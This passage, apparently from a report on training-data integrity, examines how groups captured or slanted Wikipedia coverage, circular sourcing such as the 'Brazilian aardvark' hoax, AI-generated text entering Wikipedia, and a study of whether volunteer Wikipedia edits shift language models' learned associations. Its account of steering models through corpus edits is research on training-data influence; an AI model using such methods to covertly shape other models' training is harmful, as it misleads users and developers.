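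The Wikimedia Foundation concluded that the group appeared to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. Some of the group's apparent support was fake. One editor who helped investigate the leading administrator, Kubura, said that Kubura had an "army of socks", meaning extra accounts secretly run by the same person.

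*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) dates editors' first complaints about the group to around 2007 and the first news stories to 2010. In September 2013, Croatia's education minister told pupils to use other sources, including the English Wikipedia. The group kept control for another seven years because each language edition largely governs itself and the complaints procedure shared by all Wikimedia projects repeatedly failed to settle the matter.

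Volunteers eventually did most of the work of removing the group. In November 2020 editors from across Wikimedia's projects banned Kubura from all of them, and other members of the group lost their powers. The foundation's assessment, by an anonymous outside expert, came out in June 2021, after volunteers had begun rewriting articles. It warned that the banned administrators might return under new names, and recommended that the Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions choose administrators jointly with the older Serbo-Croatian edition, from which all three had split. The foundation's head of trust and safety admitted to Smallbones that the foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks" of such splits.

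An accuracy audit might not have revealed the problem. In a 2011 study by Kubelka and Šoštarić, 24 experts compared 250 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in Croatia's national encyclopedia. They judged 91% of the Wikipedia articles neutral and only 2% not neutral. The takeover was still fairly new, and the articles may have become worse later. But even a thorough distortion of wartime history would barely show in a random sample that also covers geography, sport and mathematics.

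### The Holocaust in Poland on the English Wikipedia

The English Wikipedia would be much harder to take over as a whole. Klein (2023), in *Exposing the Holocaust Lies on the Dark Side of Wikipedia*, lists its defences: thousands of active editors, hundreds of administrators, a 12-member Arbitration Committee that rules on disputes, and the foundation's staff of about 700. Yet Klein and her fellow historian Jan Grabowski argue that a handful of editors distorted the site's account of the Holocaust in Poland for about a decade without controlling any of those bodies.

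Grabowski and Klein (2023), in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, examined 25 Wikipedia articles and nearly 300 pages where editors discuss articles and bring complaints, and interviewed editors. They concluded that the articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated Poles' role in rescuing Jews, overstated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis and blamed Jews for their own persecution. One editor had wrongly captioned a photograph of a sign in Białystok as a Jewish banner welcoming the Soviets.

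The editors prevailed mainly by arguing about sources. Under the verifiability policy, whoever settles which historians are reliable largely decides what an article can include. *"Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the Holocaust" in Poland and "self-focus bias"* (TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer, 2023) reports that these editors defended dubious authors and attacked well-known experts on the Holocaust.

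Wikipedia's procedures also helped the group. Administrators and arbitrators punish misconduct but leave disputes about content to editors, so many complaints about distortion were dismissed as content disputes. Strict word limits made it hard to explain to non-experts why an article was misleading. Grabowski and Klein needed most of 50 pages to do this. Three earlier arbitration cases had led to sanctions, including topic bans, but the arbitration committee later lifted the bans, one of them early.

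Two of the criticised editors, who use the names Piotrus and Volunteer Marek, published defences. They showed that Grabowski and Klein had undercounted academic citations of Richard C. Lukas, a historian whom the essay says Wikipedia cites too much. Klein's corrected table still supported the original conclusion. The editors also objected that the essay ignored their many useful contributions, some of which removed distortions. Nathan TeBlunthuis, who wrote the part of the column that reviews the essay, accepted that it was unsympathetic but thought its possible errors small beside the evidence. (Piotrus is Konieczny, who wrote a different part of the same column.)

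Some readers thought the review was too harsh on Lukas. One pointed out that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum lists his book *The Forgotten Holocaust* in a bibliography. Another replied that a listing is hardly an endorsement, because the same bibliography includes an author who later called COVID an attempt to replace Western culture with Jewish culture.

These replies cast more doubt on the claim in the essay's title that the distortion was "intentional" than on the essay's account of the articles. Comparing an article with scholarship can show that it is distorted, but an editor's motives are much harder to prove. Estimates of the group's size also vary. TeBlunthuis put it at around a dozen, while in Lund University's *The English Wikipedia’s coverage of Jewish-Polish relations during the Holocaust*, Grabowski spoke of five to ten people.

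The Arbitration Committee opened a case in response to the essay and published its decision in May 2023. Bri (2023) reports in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"* that the committee ruled only on editors' conduct, not on the history. The decision banned nobody from Wikipedia, though the committee blocked one account as a sockpuppet while the case was open. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that Volunteer Marek and another editor facing similar allegations could no longer edit on the topic. Neither could a third editor, who had tried to correct the distortions but had been uncivil. All three could appeal after a year.

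Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia’s Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth* reports the objections of Klein, who teaches there. Klein criticised the committee's policy of avoiding questions of content. The criticism is fair, although twelve volunteers with no training in the field might not have judged the history well.

The committee's new rule on sources may matter more than the bans. Once someone removes a source on this topic, nobody may restore it without first getting agreement, unless it is a peer-reviewed article, an academic book from a reputable publisher or an article from a reputable institution. This favours editors who challenge weak sources, but a weak source still stays until somebody notices it and removes it.

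### Paid editing

A company or government may be able to improve its image by controlling a few paragraphs about itself, so it rarely needs to control a whole topic. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* described how Portland Communications hired middlemen to edit Wikipedia articles about its clients, including the state of Qatar. The reporters analysed the edits and spoke to six former Portland employees who had been involved in some of the work. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to the reporters.

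Edits to the coverage of Qatar qualified negative press or buried it under more favourable material, and obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Other edits removed criticism of AGRA, a billion-dollar philanthropic project for African farming. The bureau traced a network of 26 sockpuppets, which Wikipedia eventually banned on suspicion of paid editing. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know reports in *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* that editors reversed the changes to AGRA's article after the violations came out.

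The bureau's reporter concluded that it is hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia. That is reasonable for plain falsehoods, and the middlemen never gained the power to block anyone who undid their work. But a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab told the bureau that small, incremental changes are likely to last longer. Moving a scandal to the bottom of an article adds no false statement, so it would not affect the supported-share score.

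The known cases are the ones that failed for the paying clients, since firms that avoided detection would not appear in any investigation. One former employee recalled, "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught."

### Disputes over political slant

People disagree about whether any group has controlled Wikipedia's coverage of Israel and Palestine. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism and defends Israel, alleges in *Editing for Hate* that a coordinated group of editors highlighted criticism of Israel and played down Palestinian violence and antisemitism. It also alleges that pro-Hamas perspectives shaped articles in the Arabic edition. Jewish Virtual Library's *ADL Report* (2025) says that the group had at least 30 members, who were much more active and coordinated than other groups of editors, especially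 after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023.

According to the Washington Examiner's *ADL report accuses Wikipedia editors of antisemitic bias*, the Wikimedia Foundation replied that its initial review found the report drew conclusions its data did not support, and complained that the ADL had not contacted the foundation. In an opinion piece in The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, a writer noted that Wikipedia's editors had voted in June 2024 to treat the ADL as an unreliable source on the conflict. The writer feared that the report and pressure from Congress would intimidate volunteers.

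Grabowski and Klein had studied one case of distortion together in detail and agreed about it, but they disagreed about the next. Klein told readers of The Forward not to trust the ADL's report on Wikipedia, saying that it had misinterpreted their research. Grabowski replied in the same newspaper with *ADL report on antisemitism on Wikipedia is accurate*.

High activity is weak evidence of coordination, because people who care about a war will edit the same articles in the same weeks without any plan. Private messages agreeing on edits in advance would be much stronger evidence. Proof of coordination wouldn't show whether the articles were wrong. To find out, somebody independent would have to compare a fair sample with the best scholarship, as Grabowski and Klein did for Poland, and on this subject the choice of scholarship would itself be controversial.

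Some of the editors the ADL criticised had already been banned from related topics. In its follow-up, *Damage Done*, the ADL complains that even banned editors' work has still not been reviewed. If so, the bans would not have changed what a model learns from the articles.

Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who is now a critic of its slant, tried in 2026 to recruit his followers to help change its rules on representing different viewpoints, and Wikipedia banned him. Britta Gustafson, a longtime Wikipedia editor, defended the ban in Techdirt, arguing that his approach broke rules meant to keep discussions fair. Such rules make it harder for an outside group to take over by numbers, but they would also protect a group that already had control.

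### How many editors it takes

If open editing is hard to capture because many people watch the text, the editions with the fewest editors should be the easiest to capture. Four neighbouring editions in closely related languages offer a rough test of this. The figures from Kharazian and colleagues are monthly averages since 2016.

| Edition | Active editors | Captured? |
|---|---|---|
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | no |
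| Bosnian | 44 | no |
| Croatian | 181 | yes, from at least 2011 to 2020 |
| Serbian | 318 | no |
| English | thousands | one topic, according to Grabowski and Klein |

Kharazian and colleagues suggest that the two smallest editions escaped capture because they weren't worth the effort. Compared with the Croatian edition, the Bosnian one had about a quarter as many readers and the Serbo-Croatian one had half as many. The Serbo-Croatian edition attracted people who were tired of nationalist arguments, and an editor who works mainly on the Croatian edition called it "invisible" to most Croatian internet users. Low readership can therefore protect a small community, but that protection may not last if AI developers begin to use its text.

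The Serbian edition was as tempting a target as the Croatian one; each was read on about 4 million devices a month. One of the Serbian edition's founders said he made anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This spread the powers among many people before any one group could hold them all. On the Croatian edition, the founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and their successors promoted people they knew. Kharazian and colleagues also think the Croatian edition was more exposed because it preferred personal, informal arrangements to formal rules.

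This explanation is plausible, but it rests on 15 interviews held after the events and a close study of only two editions. Many other differences between the two editions would explain the outcome just as well. The praise for the Serbian edition's early openness comes largely from a man who helped create it.

Having few editors can be a result of capture as well as a cause, since the Croatian administrators blocked their critics and discouraged newcomers. By early 2022, after the group had lost control, more than 200 people a month were making at least five edits. By July 2024 the number had fallen to about 135, slightly lower than in 2014, when the group was in charge.

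The English case shows why a large total number of editors can mislead. Suppose ten committed editors each join half of the disputes on a topic, and 5,000 other editors each join one dispute in 2,500. An average dispute will then involve five of the committed editors and two of the others. Doubling the number of other editors would add only two more per dispute. Wikipedia's disputes aren't supposed to be decided by vote, but it is hard to show a consensus against people who are always in the majority. Gustafson defends Wikipedia's rules but concedes that its "second-tier articles" don't consistently get robust attention.

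The number of independent people watching a subject is a better guide to the risk of capture than the number editing the encyclopedia. It also matters whether those people can remove administrators who abuse their position. The Croatian case partly supports the argument by Evans and colleagues that decentralised bodies are harder to capture, because editors could eventually appeal to a wider community that the administrators did not control, though that community took about ten years to help them.

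These cases do not show how often a group takes control of a text. Wikipedia has over 300 language editions, but one thoroughly documented takeover does not mean that the risk is one in 300. Croatian speakers noticed the problem, newspapers covered it and the foundation paid for an expert. A smaller edition might attract no newspaper coverage and have few readers able to compare its articles on history with other accounts. Published cases also make attackers look more successful than they are, because researchers rarely write about attempts that fail in the first week.

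### Grokipedia and its owner

In March 2026, an account on X shared the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's story about Portland as proof that Wikipedia was corrupt, and praised Elon Musk's rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia, because it "can't be corrupted". Musk reposted this to his 236 million followers with the comment "Yeah." The bureau's *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* called the post a complete distortion of its findings.

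Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI, created Grokipedia by starting from hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles and adding material from the rest of the web. Musk said that programmers told it to go through the million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete." A public relations firm can't edit Grokipedia directly, but if its slanted paragraph was on Wikipedia when Grok copied the article, Grok could have copied that paragraph too.

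In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Bill Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports finding 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him. Seven seemed to be pure inventions. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors; at Grokipedia's error rate, it would have had four. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name and credited him with 19 years in the minor leagues. Both Grokipedia articles were labeled as fact-checked by Grok.

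Adair's biography alone can't give an error rate for Grokipedia, and he also found things to praise. Grok had searched obscure websites and found details that Wikipedia lacked, and he thought it could add balance to some articles. Wikipedia's article about him contained no criticism of his work. But Adair also cites other assessments, which found that Grokipedia relies on low-credibility sources, promotes conspiracy theories and sometimes leans right.

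Readers can propose corrections to Grokipedia and see whether they are approved, but the site discloses much less about its changes than Wikipedia does. In spring 2026 it stopped updating without explanation, and for about five months, until late September, nobody outside the company could get an error fixed. On Wikipedia, a newcomer could still correct an error even if all the existing volunteers stopped working.

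In June 2025 Musk wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. Grokipedia, which appeared that October, fits the rewriting part of this plan. If xAI, which owns both Grok and Grokipedia, trained a later Grok on Grokipedia, the false baseball career would become training data. If xAI also graded the model's answers against Grokipedia, its grader would count the claim as supported.

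Grokipedia also reaches users of other companies' chatbots. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia nine times when the paper's journalists asked it more than a dozen questions, mostly on obscure subjects. This is evidence that a rival's chatbot will use Grokipedia, but it doesn't show how often, because the journalists chose the questions. Users who see the citation can at least decide whether to trust the source.

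### Corpora vetted by a state

China's government uses rules as well as text to influence what models learn. In December 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, which works under the country's internet regulator, released a vetted Chinese-language corpus for training models. Two months later, the national committee for cybersecurity standards told developers to sample each source of training data before using it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful. The committee's list of harms includes violence and discrimination, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the national image.

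The 5% rule is looser than corpus anchoring because it filters sources without naming one text as the standard of truth. It controls the model mainly by omission. A developer who drops a news archive because of its political articles also loses its accurate reporting on other subjects, and the remaining text may all be true. Checking the model's statements against that text would reveal errors, but not which subjects the regulator had excluded.

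## Circular sourcing: when the corpus is confirmed by its own copies

Readers who distrust a corpus because of who edits or owns it can check its claims against other sources. That only helps if those sources didn't get the claims from the corpus. *Circular sourcing* occurs when another source takes a claim from the corpus and the corpus then cites that source as support, so the claim appears to have independent confirmation when it doesn't.

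### How the coati became an aardvark

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, an American relative of the raccoon. He and his brother had seen coatis at Iguaçu Falls in Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks, which are unrelated African animals. As a private joke, Breves added that the coati was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". He gave no source, and nobody had used the phrase online before.

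About a year later Breves searched for the phrase and found it on hundreds of websites about coatis. In June 2010 The Independent, the Daily Express and Metro used it in reports on exotic animals living wild in Britain. It also appeared in the Daily Mail, a book from the University of Chicago and a scholarly work from Cambridge. Someone then cited one of the newspaper articles in Wikipedia as the source for the nickname. The nickname stayed on Wikipedia until May 2014, when The New Yorker exposed the hoax and editors removed it.

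The nickname had violated Wikipedia's verifiability policy, and the citation brought it into compliance, although nobody had learned anything new about coatis. An editor who doubted the name now had to dispute a newspaper article.

Editors can detect such loops by using Wikipedia's edit history to check whether a source was published before the claim was added. A source published before July 2008 couldn't have copied Breves, but no such source existed. A later source might still be independent, but somebody has to find out where its writer got the claim. Comparing the dates takes a few minutes, but editors only do it once they suspect a problem, and they are less likely to suspect one when the claim has a footnote.

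The nickname now has a Wiktionary entry, *Brazilian aardvark*, which quotes examples of its use, including a 2013 headline in a Buckinghamshire newspaper about an escaped coati. A mistaken name can become correct if enough people use it, but repeating the wrong date of birth or the wrong safe dose of a drug doesn't make it right.

### Five reports with one origin

Suppose a reader thinks an odd claim has a 10% chance of being true. Any outlet that looked into it independently would report it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so

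*odds after the reports = odds before × 4ᵏ*

where *k* is the number of separate origins behind the reports, not the number of reports. The odds start at 1 to 9. With these invented figures, five reports can mean very different things:

| Separate origins behind the five reports | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 5 | 99% |

Five independent reports make the claim almost certain. Five reports with one origin leave it probably false, and five hundred would do no better.

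Copying adds some evidence if the people who copy also check. If four of the five outlets took the story from the first, but each of the four would have dropped half of the false stories it looked at, each would double the odds that the claim is true. The probability would then be 88%, as high as with three independent origins. The newspapers that printed "Brazilian aardvark" seem not to have checked the name with a zoologist.

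The British reports probably weren't independent of each other either. The Independent, the Express and Metro all ran theirs on 21 June 2010 and placed the animals in Cumbria, which suggests a shared press release or study. A developer who tried to check Wikipedia by searching the web for agreement would have found the nickname confirmed hundreds of times.

### News sites that nobody wrote

A false claim can also start outside Wikipedia and enter it through a cited source. The French news site Next has been cataloguing French-language sites that look like newspapers but consist mostly of AI-generated text. Truong (2026) reports in *IA et faux médias* that the list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 by November 2026. The share of French people who visited at least one of the 250 most popular of these sites rose from 25% to almost 40% between October 2025 and April 2026.

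LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the AI-generated news sites listed by Next. That is about one listed site in nine, with an average of 14 references each. Next identifies the sites by eye, but Wikipedia's volunteers found no false positives when they checked an earlier list of just over 800. Their check didn't show that the claims cited to these sites were false, and many may be true, since such sites also copy real journalism.

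These references become circular if the model that generated a news story had learned the claim from Wikipedia. This is harder to discover than the coati loop, because a generated article doesn't show which training text a sentence came from. Next and Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France, are working on a tool to help volunteers find references to the listed sites. Volunteers wouldn't have to trace each claim, but somebody would have to keep the list up to date, and Next adds dozens of sites a week.

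English also has plenty of this material. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) describes how the firm Graphite ran 55,400 English web articles, chosen at random from a large public archive, through three AI detectors. Mainly AI-generated articles reached 48% of new articles within two years of ChatGPT's release, and the share has stayed at around half since early 2025. Far fewer than half of new footnotes should lead to such pages, because editors don't choose their sources at random. But an editor who looks for a second source today is more likely than before to find an AI paraphrase of the first.

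### Measuring AI text in Wikipedia

AI text can also enter Wikipedia articles directly, which creates a second loop. A chatbot produces a false sentence, an editor who believes it pastes it into an article, the next snapshot includes it, and a later model learns it. If developers reward that model for agreeing with Wikipedia, they reward it for repeating an earlier model's mistake.

The first step is the easiest to measure. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) tested recently created pages with two detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars. Their thresholds were set so that they wrongly flagged 1% of pages from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. At that setting, the detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles.

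A 1% false positive rate matters more when few articles are AI-written. If the detectors flagged exactly 5% of new articles and caught every AI-written one, about 4% of new articles would actually be AI-written, and people would have written roughly one in five of the flagged articles. If the detectors instead missed 30% of the AI-written articles, the true share would be nearly 6%. Brooks and colleagues present their figures as lower bounds.

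Many of the later figures come from Pangram, an AI detector sold by Pangram Labs. By its estimates, AI wrote about 20% of new Wikipedia articles and drafts in late 2025, and 15–16% in early 2026. The company benefits if people think the problem is large and its product accurate. Counting drafts may also raise the figures, because many drafts never become articles.

Some outside evidence suggests that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes a test by researchers at Princeton, the University of Mississippi and Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia. They gave the detector student edits made between 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT, without the dates, and it labelled all of them human. Pew Research Center also got very low estimates of AI writing when it ran one version of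 Pangram on web pages from before ChatGPT. Wiki Education has an interest in the result, since Pangram gives it the service free, but a result on edits made before ChatGPT would be hard to fake.

These tests can't show how much AI text the detector misses. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) acknowledges having no good way to measure this, and identifies "humanizers", tools that reword AI text to make it look human, as a concern. The fall from 20% to 15–16% could therefore mean that editors were using less AI text or that Pangram was missing more of it.

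*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) reports a much smaller AI impact, about 1% in certain categories of articles. This is compatible with the other estimates because it measures influence on a category's text, while they measure the share of new pages that a detector flags. Most of Wikipedia is older than ChatGPT, so even a large share of AI-written new articles changes the whole slowly. The 20% figure therefore matters less to a developer who trains on a full snapshot than to one whose chatbot answers questions about recent events.

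### Real sources that don't support the sentence

AI-written text can be accurate, so the share of it in Wikipedia is not an error rate. Wiki Education has come closest to finding out what is wrong with such text. Of the 3,078 articles that people in Wiki Education's programmes had created since 2022, Pangram flagged 178 as AI-written, none of which predated ChatGPT. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles.

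More than two-thirds of the flagged articles cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence. Only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had invented references, which had been the expected problem.

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that looks for AI-written text, found an extreme example in the article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*. 林 (2026) explains in the Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that an AI-written passage in the article cited real but irrelevant German and French publications, and that the French one was about a different creature. The volunteers have to open each source and work out which sentences, if any, it supports. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* traces the group to a few editors who had noticed unnatural writing,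 but odd phrasing doesn't reliably show whether a footnote is right.

Wiki Education's staff acknowledge that a sentence that fails this check may still be true. They also don't give a failure rate for the articles that Pangram classified as human-written, and students have always misread sources, so it isn't clear how much of the failure rate is due to AI. But a rate near 100% of cited sentences would be extraordinary for a human writer, so the chatbots would probably still do worse in a comparison.

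Those chatbots are now obsolete, but in September 2026 Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, thought newer models still had the same fault. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), he describes current models as able to produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but bad at linking a particular claim to a particular source. If he is right, AI-written articles may be getting more accurate without getting easier to verify.

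A supported-share score compares a model's claim with the Wikipedia article, not with the publications in the article's footnotes. Corpus anchoring would therefore use every one of these unsupported sentences as a standard of truth.

### AI translations and small languages

AI can add errors to Wikipedia even when it translates, which seems a safer use because the facts are already in the original article. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that in 2026 editors examined the work of the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of chatbots. They found that a draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a book page that didn't mention the family.

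To avoid picking only bad translations, an editor named Lebleu checked the first few on a list and found swapped sources and unsourced sentences. The article on the French Senate election of 1879 had new paragraphs whose sources were about something else.

OKA advertised a job paying $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. A translator working the full 40 hours would have two to eight hours per article. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that errors "absolutely do occur", but said that OKA pays by the hour, sets no fixed quota and requires translators to check their text against the cited sources. He blamed some of the worst cases on people who had worked unusually fast. OKA has since added a second AI model to compare each finished draft with the original, to supplement human review.

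That comparison should catch sentences that the first model added, but not a mistake in the original, which even a perfect translation would carry into another language. If five language editions then agree, a reader may count them as five sources even though they all come from one.

Editors chose not to ban OKA's translations. A translator who gets four valid warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked if it happens again. Editors may then delete that person's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. Zimmermann would have preferred rules that applied to everyone.

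The English Wikipedia has enough volunteers to run such checks, but small editions may not. In 2025 Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition. Its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, had asked for the closure after finding that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written most of its articles, often with machine translation. Models have little other Greenlandic text to learn from, so bad translations could teach them bad Greenlandic as well as false facts, and their next translations could be worse. The closure is good evidence that machine text overwhelmed one small edition, but it doesn't show that this text has already damaged later models.

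### The March 2026 guideline

Wikipedia's editors first made AI-written articles easier to remove. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes a rule that lets an administrator quickly delete an AI-generated article that meets certain criteria. 林 notes that a high detector score alone isn't enough.

In March 2026 the English Wikipedia went further and adopted a guideline against adding chatbot text to articles. According to Wiki Education, it still allows minor copyediting and AI-assisted translation, which had caused trouble at OKA. That June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales defended its general caution about AI. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as saying that newer models invent less but that the problem remains "very, very bad".

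The guideline protects people who merely write like a chatbot. Under the passage quoted in Dakota Free Press' *beat it bots wikipedia only allows humans to write and edit articles* (2026), no one can be punished for stylistic signs alone, and editors should consider whether the text follows the core content policies. This protection may not always work. In an online discussion, *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, someone who has been an editor for 16 years complains of a false accusation and of formal complaints that had no result. This is only the editor's account, but detectors with a 1% error rate would produce some cases like it.

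There is little evidence yet of what the guideline has achieved. The share of student work that Pangram flagged in Wiki Education's programme peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%, but the fall began that autumn, months before the guideline. Wiki Education credits its training and the automatic emails it sends when Pangram flags a student's text. In autumn 2025 only 5% of participants had flagged text in live articles, compared with the 25% it had expected from the earlier trend. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the emails, and some students may have learned to disguise AI text instead of no longer using it. Most newcomers to Wikipedia don't get these emails.

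### Has a false claim gone all the way round?

Researchers and editors have documented several parts of the AI loop. Wikipedia contains chatbot text, and the cited sources did not support much of the text that Wiki Education checked. Chatbot text also spreads within the encyclopedia. Pangram flagged some students' work because they had copied an AI-written section from an existing article to work on. Ross says that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, and that people promoting a product or a cause have therefore begun to target even obscure articles.

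The damage to later models is less certain. Huang et al. warn that retrieval might work less well if AI text contaminates the corpus, and that translation benchmarks built from Wikipedia might give inflated scores. These predictions are reasonable and partly based on simulations, but they don't show a false claim passing from one model to another. Training Grok on Grokipedia would deliberately feed Grok's output back into its training, but someone would still have to trace a particular error from Grok to Grokipedia and into the newly trained model to show that it had been passed on.

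None of these studies traces a single false claim from a chatbot into Wikipedia and then into a later model's answers. Doing so would require the original chatbot answer, the dated edit that added the claim to an article, and a later model that repeats the claim when earlier ones did not. The coati case was traceable because Breves had invented a phrase that nobody else had used. A wrong date of birth is not distinctive in this way, and a later model might have picked it up from another website or made the same mistake independently. The cleanest way to rule out these explanations is to train one model on text that includes the false sentence and another on text that leaves it out.

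## Do models absorb what the corpus says: training experiments

One study came fairly close to training one model with a set of Wikipedia edits and another without them. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) asked whether volunteers could edit Wikipedia to change how language models handle animal welfare. The volunteers, a loose coalition called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians (PAW), add sourced passages on animal welfare to articles about fast-food chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. They had made 125 edits across 115 pages. One edit described a restaurant company's promise to stop using eggs from battery cages and a campaign group's complaint that progress was slow.

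Alexa Gnauck belongs to PAW, and all three researchers are affiliated with animal welfare organisations. They recommend Wikipedia editing to campaigners as a cheap way of influencing AI, so they have an interest in finding that it works. They describe the edits as factual and compliant with Wikipedia's policies, but the paper includes no independent check of this. If they are right, volunteers would have no reason to revert the edits as they would vandalism, and a fact-checker would mark every sentence correct, yet the edits would still change which subjects a model associates with a company.

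### Tracing an answer to a document

Two of the three experiments used *data attribution*, which estimates how much a particular training document contributed to a model's answer. The ideal method would be to train the model twice, once with the document and once without it:

*influence of a document = prediction error without it − prediction error with it*

Doing this for every document would take one training run per document, so researchers approximate it.

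The first experiment used a method called TrackStar, which compares *gradients*. A text's gradient is the set of small changes to a model's parameters (its internal numbers) that would make the model better at predicting that text. If a document and a question have similar gradients, training on the document should help the model answer the question.

Brazilek and colleagues paired 36 PAW passages with 36 other passages from the same articles, on subjects such as a company's history or finances. Using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, they scored all 72 passages against 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 general questions about the same companies and people. PAW passages made up 68.0% of the five highest-scoring passages per question for the animal welfare questions and 51.7% for the general ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

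This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A passage about hens in cages should match a question about hens better than a passage about store locations does, whoever wrote it. TrackStar can also score documents the model never trained on, so a high score doesn't show that PAW's edits had already influenced Llama.

For the second method, MAGIC, the researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 118 PAW passages and 118 random chunks of Wikipedia. MAGIC then worked backwards through the saved record of the run to estimate the effect of removing each passage. They did this with the passages in five different orders. In every case, the ten most influential passages for the animal welfare questions all came from PAW, compared with four to six of the top ten for the general questions. Passages with specific promises and dates tended to have the most influence. Brazilek and colleagues' own test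 found a small difference on the general questions in four of the five runs, although they write that the edits had no effect on those questions.

The estimates seem sound. The researchers checked them by leaving out groups of passages, five groups per run, and MAGIC ranked the groups' effects correctly in all ten runs. The paper puts the odds of a single run doing this by luck at less than 1 in 10²³. That can't be right, because five groups would fall into the correct order by luck one time in 120, but ten perfect rankings are still convincing.

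In the third experiment, they trained one copy of the small model on the PAW passages and another on the random passages, then measured each copy's *perplexity* on both sets. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words, or pieces of words, that a model is choosing between, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Model | Perplexity on PAW passages | Perplexity on random passages |
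|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on PAW passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The paper's headline figure, a 32% improvement on animal welfare text, compares 8.4 with 12.4. The improvement over the original model was 29%. The abstract describes the test text as held out from training, but according to the methods section, the researchers tested each copy on the same two sets of passages used for training. A copy that had memorised a few phrases would also have improved.

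### What Wikipedia itself contributed

None of the three experiments tested how a chatbot answers questions. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they had no comparison text about animal welfare by other writers. Their results therefore show only that training on passages about animal welfare makes a model better at predicting those passages. Training on newspaper articles about the same subject might have improved those predictions just as much.

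Readers discussing the preprint online suggested ways to isolate Wikipedia's effect. One was to compare claims that are on Wikipedia with claims that aren't, matched by how likely they are to be true and how often they appear elsewhere. Another was to find a model whose training text included only about half of the PAW edits and test it on all of them. Either would be a considerable improvement, though researchers would also have to account for websites that copy Wikipedia.

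Brazilek and colleagues argue that PAW's edits have already shaped the leading models. A large model may train on 15 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), compared with about 1 trillion for their small model. But developers give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it several times, so the researchers estimate that the edits' effect would be only two to five times weaker in a large model.

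That calculation wrongly starts from the small model's original trillion tokens, when the measured effects came from a short extra round of training in which PAW's passages were half of the documents. If each of the 118 passages were 300 tokens long and counted nine times, as in the paper's example of extra weight, they would make up only one token in 47 million of the large model's training text. Brazilek and colleagues also point out that news stories and press releases repeat many of the same facts. This makes large models more likely to know those facts, but Wikipedia less likely to be the reason.

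### A fixed number of documents

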